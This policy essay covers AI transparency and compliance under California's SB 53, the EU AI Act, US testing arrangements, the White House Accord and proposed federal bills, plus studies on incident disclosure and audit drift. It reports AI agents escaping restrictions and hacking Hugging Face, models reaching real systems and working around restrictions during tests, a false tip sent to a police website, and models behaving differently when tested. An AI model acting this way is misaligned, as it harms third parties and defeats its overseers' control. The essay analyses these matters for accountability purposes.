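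In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A developer could therefore comply fully with the law's reporting requirements without reporting one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

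*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state the following month to "expand safeguards" in the law. The request is some evidence that the company does not regard the current duties as a heavy burden. But OpenAI made it after the damage was done, when stricter rules were likely anyway and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) could describe the hack as proof of what the company's models can do.

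Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*) and sued the company on 16 November. He blames the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The lawsuit relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), so a ruling may not settle what SB 53 requires.

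The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, the number of incidents developers report under SB 53 will be a poor guide to how many occur.

Bonta's office had also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualised images, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Both cases began with harm that outsiders could see, not with a missing or inadequate document. The state's first annual reports on incidents are not due until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so there are no official figures yet for the law's first year.

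*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. On this view, the law is partly working if its first year exposes gaps in the reporting threshold. But a hack revealed the gap, not the documents that companies must file, and the state will learn little from those documents if vague ones satisfy the law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

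### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could take enforcement action only from August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the act did not change these dates.

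A company can show that it complies with the act by following a code of practice published in July 2025, or in some other way. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney did not sign. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

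Companies that signed the code scored about 11 points higher in the Index than those that did not. The code cannot explain this gap, because most of the companies had prepared their reports before it appeared. But it may have somewhat influenced what companies consider a risk. Google added harmful manipulation, which the code also lists as a risk, to its safety framework.

Most of the documents the act requires go to regulators or business customers. The main exception is a public summary of the data used to train a model, which should help writers, artists and others find out whether a company has used their work. Every provider must publish this summary, even if it did not sign the code, and the AI Office supplies a six-page template.

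*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training-content summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in a January 2026 search, five months after the duty to publish them began. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, so the grace period for older models did not cover it. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral did not reply.

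The researchers found four summaries, all from smaller or less commercial developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. They graded each on up to 242 points, such as whether it named the main data sources and was easy to find. The Swiss public project Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Summaries from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI also scored above 80% for transparency.

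Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered one question about data sources by saying that it obeys privacy law, and it left out whole sections. But Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft has until 2027 to publish a proper summary and may not have meant this document to be one.

The search could have missed some summaries, since the law does not specify exactly where companies must put them. But it is unlikely to have missed every summary from the six best-known developers, which the researchers checked first. The template was only a few days old when the duty began, which supports the companies' claim that they needed time, although a small public project filled it in almost perfectly.

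Disclosure was less risky for the developers that complied. Apertus and Hugging Face's model are open projects whose makers want others to study them, and Bria trains only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose. A company facing copyright lawsuits takes a much greater risk by listing its sources. It also faced no fine before August 2026. The expected-penalty model predicts that such a company would wait. A new search would show whether it disclosed its sources once the AI Office could impose fines.

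### Decline or selective disclosure?

The January 2026 search is a single measurement and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so neither can show a decline. The voluntary record is longer, but it is evidence of a decline only at some companies, such as Meta and OpenAI. The six companies that the Index scored every time had a higher average score in 2025 than in 2023, even though many of the questions had become harder.

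There is better evidence that companies choose what to disclose according to how much disclosure could hurt them. In the 2025 Index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, which help to sell the models. Only four published risk tests when they released the model. Eight listed the protections they had added during training, but only three published evidence that the protections worked. All 13 published terms of use, which can help a company in court. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which could reveal that a model had already seen some of the answers.

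Cost may be one reason companies withhold information, but another may be that they don't have it. Measuring whether a protection works is harder than listing it, so a company may not have the result. But naming a cloud supplier, or publishing a report the company has published for earlier models, involves no similar difficulty. A company can also do well on one kind of disclosure and badly on another. IBM had the highest score in the Index's history, but it is not on METR's list of published safety frameworks, although it signed the Seoul commitments.

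OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes to their frameworks are the clearest sign of decline. They affect what the companies promise, not whether they keep their promises, so a researcher who checks each company against its current framework would miss the decline. The researcher would have to check today's models against the version in force when the company first signed.

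## Regulators, visibility and audits under frontier AI rules

Anyone can compare two versions of a company's safety framework if the company has published both. Outsiders have much less evidence of whether frontier developers are meeting their other duties. Usually only a company's own staff know whether it has reported every incident or kept its model weights secure, so a regulator has to rely on inspections, auditors or people inside the company.

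### Who could notice a breach

| Duty | Who could notice a breach | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, model card or training-data summary | Anyone | The document is not on the company's website |
| Follow the published framework | Staff, and sometimes outsiders | Another published document contradicts it |
| Report serious incidents | Staff, and sometimes the victim | Internal logs, or damage to someone else's system |
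| Secure model weights and limit internal use | Staff and inspectors | Access records and security tests |

Missing documents are the easiest breach to find. Blankvoort and colleagues found with only a web search that six well-known developers had no training-data summaries. Outsiders can check whether a company follows its framework only when the company publishes something that exposes a conflict. For example, the Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had announced the model's risk level.

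Incidents are harder to see from outside. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four such cases by the end of September, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

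Anthropic described more cases in its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The police had received the tip at once but marked it as spam, and apparently could not tell that an AI had sent it, so even the target of an incident may not recognise it as one.

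The false tip did little harm and was far below California's threshold for a mandatory report. But a similar delay could affect incidents that meet the threshold, because SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models badly discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

The theft of model weights may leave even less evidence, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. A company with poor security may never learn of the theft.

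### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can alert a regulator when a developer breaches a duty that outsiders cannot observe. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report a violation of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risks. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. The EU's AI Office opened its own anonymous channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

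California's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who notices that too many people can copy a model's weights. A company can also reduce the number of protected employees by keeping its safety team small.

Whistleblowers have already influenced the debate in Congress. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups cited several whistleblower accounts, along with the summer's incidents, as reasons for binding rules (ARI, 2026). But the number of whistleblower reports cannot be used as a compliance rate, because insiders come forward unpredictably and a company with no whistleblowers may have either good security or frightened staff.

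### What public incident records can show

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to judge compliance from public accounts of AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the public AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit. They then used software to search the reports for words suggesting monitoring, notification, human oversight or the withdrawal of a system, and compared the results with provisions of the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

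Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Where the duty to report serious incidents seemed relevant, 82.9% of cases showed no sign of a report. Companies detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the others to light.

These percentages do not show how often companies broke the law. A news story about a faulty product rarely describes the maker's monitoring, and a company may report an incident to a regulator in confidence. The AI Act's monitoring duty also covers only high-risk systems on the EU market, and it had not begun to apply when the study appeared. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence can reflect limited reporting rather than a real failure. But when reports don't mention monitoring, they count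 this as non-compliance with the AI Act, whereas for the GDPR they put 92% of relevant incidents in a separate category for insufficient evidence.

In the study, 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. Part of this gap results from how monitoring was measured, because the software used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring.

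The small number of internal detections may also be misleading. Suppose companies catch 900 of 1,000 failures but only five of those become public, while outsiders discover and publicise the other 100. The database would contain 105 incidents, and companies would appear to have caught about 5% of failures when they had caught 90%. Finding the true share would require a regulator with the power and staff to inspect a random sample of companies' internal records.

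### Four regulators

| Authority | Main powers over frontier developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's attorney general | Subpoena records and sue | $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Receive companies' disclosures and incident reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
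| US Commerce Department | Test models that companies submit, and restrict their export | Can take a model off the market |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest legal powers of the four. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but their work also includes promoting AI research and its use in industry, so the number who can investigate a frontier developer is much smaller.

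California relies on its attorney general, who also enforces the state's other laws. He can subpoena a company once he suspects something, as he did with OpenAI, but SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections. New York's RAISE Act creates a specialised office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement. Developers will have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. In both states, the reporting period starts only once the company has noticed the problem.

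The penalties differ even more than the powers. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could save €10 million by skipping a security measure. The maximum EU fine would be €600 million, so in the expected-penalty model a 2% chance of paying it would make the developer comply. A California fine of $1 million for a single violation would not be enough, even if it were certain. To deter the developer, the state would have to prove many violations, or the company would have to care more about its reputation than about the fine.

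### Checks before release and duties afterwards

The Commerce Department can act faster than the others. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

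A ban on release gets quick results because anyone can see whether the model is still on sale, and the company loses money every day it is off the market. The regulator doesn't have to find a hidden breach or win a court case. By contrast, the European Commission's case over X's ad repository has taken years.

But a check before release gives the regulator less influence over what happens later. Once the model is on sale, the company no longer needs approval, but it must still protect the weights and watch for incidents. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. A check before release also would not have prevented the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, because those models were still being tested when they reached outside systems. Rules on testing and internal use would have to apply before that check.

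The American system is also hard for outsiders to assess because the government has kept its framework for testing models private, as Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews and that Congress needs the framework to write good laws.

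There is good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass, and some questions might reveal how to carry out an attack. But these reasons don't justify withholding the rules about which models need review, what result counts as a failure and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the department treats similar models alike, and smaller developers cannot easily prepare.

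### How long an audit result stays true

An audit describes a system on the date of the test, and AI companies change their systems often. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly an audit result could become out of date. The study asked language models to act as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether and how much to invest.

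The profiles differed only in the founder's name and pronouns, which signalled gender and origin, and in the university the founder had attended. For each pitch, each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, which made 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five companies.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the service Facchini had used to reach DeepSeek's model no longer offered it on the same terms. GPT-4.1 had the same full name, including the date that identifies a fixed version, and the prompts were identical, but its pattern of bias had changed. It gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others on average in 2025, and about €13,000 more in 2026. Its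 preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared.

The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single change. A joint test of nine effects found a difference that would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. But none of the nine was individually significant when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample and corrected for testing several effects at once. The 2025 records also do not show which model answered. OpenAI may have changed how it runs GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name, and the outputs are not enough to tell which.

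When a new model replaces an old one, bias can shift to an outcome that the existing audit doesn't measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who measured only those amounts would have reported a large improvement. New York's auditors could make a similar mistake if they kept calculating the same ratio after an employer began to use a tool's scores differently.

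Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round, at least on the pitch that all of them judged. An old audit could therefore still show the correct direction of a bias after its estimate of the size had become wrong.

Employers that buy access to a model may get little warning that it will change. OpenAI and Mistral each say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave only three months for a model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one model to a newer one. It disclosed this in its list of changes, but the old name still worked. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes, but these were standard public terms, and large customers may negotiate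 better ones.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a yearly audit. If changes that invalidate the result arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the audit describes the system in use for an expected share of the year equal to

(1 − *e*⁻ʳ) / *r*.

With one such change a year, the share is about 63%, and with three it is 32%. The real share may be higher because many updates will not affect the property the auditor tested, but the employer does not know which updates matter without a new test.

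Facchini therefore proposes that any change to the model should trigger a new audit, and that every response should state which version produced it. Auditors could also test several models from the same family to find biases they share. These proposals are sensible, but the study covers only one artificial task, and Facchini developed its theory after seeing the first two rounds of results. The study shows that an audit can go out of date within a year, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

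Frontier developers have less excuse for an outdated audit than their customers do, because they decide when their models and the safeguards around them change. Facchini notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July with the same weights and a new safety filter. An auditor who had tested the model with its old filter would need to repeat at least the tests that depend on the filter. A sensible rule would combine a yearly audit of the company's procedures with shorter tests after each important change to a model or its safeguards.

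### The White House Accord

The most immediate American plan for outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord describes four layers of control:

- Systems that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
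- An internal team that checks whether these systems work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments and deadlines the companies agreed to. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

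Outsiders will easily be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has named its auditor. All six companies could reach full formal compliance on 31 December by announcing their auditors, before any auditor had examined a model and a month before the minimum standards were due. The standards will be internal, so a company could also make its audit easier by setting undemanding ones.

The company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out the greatest risks. Two companies could then make the same claim after very different audits.

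Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. But her criticism is easy to verify because the accord is only two pages long. The accord also doesn't specify how much access auditors will get, how often they will return or whether anyone will re-check their findings.

The board committee could correct some of these weaknesses. Directors who are independent of management might choose a demanding auditor and insist on full access, because they could face lawsuits if they ignored a known danger. But they have a duty to the company's shareholders, and the accord does not require them to publish what they learn.

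Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. ARI and its allies had already asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who would check the developers and when.

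The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July 2026 would have required independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties depending on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor might compare a company's conduct with its own framework. As under SB 53, the company would then have a reason to promise less. If developers also chose and paid their auditors, they would control both the standard and the person applying it.

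Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. This would put the present informal system into law, and the government, rather than an auditor hired by the company, would decide whether a model is safe enough. The requirement would be easy to enforce because an unapproved release would be obvious. Its value would depend on how well the regulator tested the model and whether a major update needed new approval.

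The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could directly observe security, internal use and incidents, where outsiders are least able to check compliance, and they would not depend on the company for their next contract. But evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies and having a second team repeat some of their tests would reduce this risk, though rotation would waste some of the knowledge they had built up.

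The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could then owe money for a hack by its model even if it had followed every procedure, which would give it a reason to prevent incidents that no auditor had anticipated. Liability might also make developers more reluctant to disclose incidents that the victims had not noticed. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

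None of the three is close to passing. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Cost is a serious problem for small developers but a weak objection to auditing the six companies that signed the accord. Desai warns that smaller firms might be unable to afford a very expensive process, leaving gaps in the market. Duties that depend on a developer's size, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would largely avoid this, but they would also leave out a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. The threshold should therefore depend on what a model can do as well as how much its developer earns.

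Secrecy is a stronger objection, because an auditor who can copy model weights or security plans gives spies another person to steal them from. This risk justifies controlling auditors' access but not denying it. Auditors can work on the company's premises and equipment, and most tests of a model's behaviour don't require a copy of its weights. A public report can state which controls the auditor tested and whether they worked, without explaining how to defeat them.

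The shortage of experts may be the hardest problem. Desai notes that people who understand how models behave often lack experience auditing a company's controls, and that auditors often lack the technical knowledge. Many people with the technical skills work for the companies that need auditing, or may want to. If only a few firms can do the work, assigning auditors at random becomes difficult, and a firm that loses one of six clients loses a large share of its business.

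Audit firms have begun to combine auditing with technical testing. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a certification company. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests would catch changes that a yearly audit misses, though a company could still alter a model between tests. They would also require four times as many hours from experts, who are already in short supply, unless software can run most of the tests.
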